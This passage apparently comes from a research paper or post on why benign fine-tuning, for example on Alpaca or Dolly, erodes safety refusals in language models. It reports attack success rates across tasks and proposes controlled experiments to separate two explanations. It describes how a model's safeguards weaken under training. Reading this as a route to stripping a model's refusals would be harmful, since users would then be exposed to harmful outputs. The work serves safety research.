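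The ordinary runs again show that leaving refusals out of the training data can't alone explain the size of the safety loss, since all three tasks left them out and ASR still ranged from 6.2 to 66.0 percent. Mathematics and code give a model much more practice in answering requests at length than sentiment labels do. The short replies in the sentiment task may also have lowered its ASR by giving the judge little text to rate as harmful. If the same penalty also preserved IFEval scores on these tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that the losses in safety and instruction following are linked.

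### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on data such as Alpaca and Dolly, which give the model practice at formatted, helpful answers but not at refusals. Both explanations predict that refusals will fall first after such training, so repeating it on newer models can't show which is right. Fine-tuning on data that contain neither behaviour, and on data that contain refusals but no formatted answers, would help distinguish them.

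| Fine-tuning data | Omission predicts | Thinness predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatted answers, no refusals | Refusals fall first | Refusals fall first |
| Neither | Both fall at similar speeds | Refusals fall first |
| Refusals, no formatted answers | Format falls as fast as refusals did in the opposite case | Format falls more slowly than refusals did in the opposite case |

For the last case, researchers could fine-tune a model on a mix of refusals of harmful requests and one-sentence factual answers, then test it on lists, JSON and length limits. Practising refusals should protect them under either explanation, so researchers would need to compare how fast format-following falls when the data omit it with how fast refusals fall when the data omit them. The runs would need matching settings and two behaviours that start out equally well learned, unlike those in the toy experiment.

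Even if refusals still eroded first, the reason might be their form rather than their connection with safety. To test this, researchers could train a model to decline cooking questions with a fixed apology, using as many examples and training steps as for harmful requests, and then fine-tune it on data that include neither topic. Both kinds of refusal would depend on a short learned opening and be absent from the new data. If they disappeared equally quickly, that would suggest that such openings are fragile whatever their subject.
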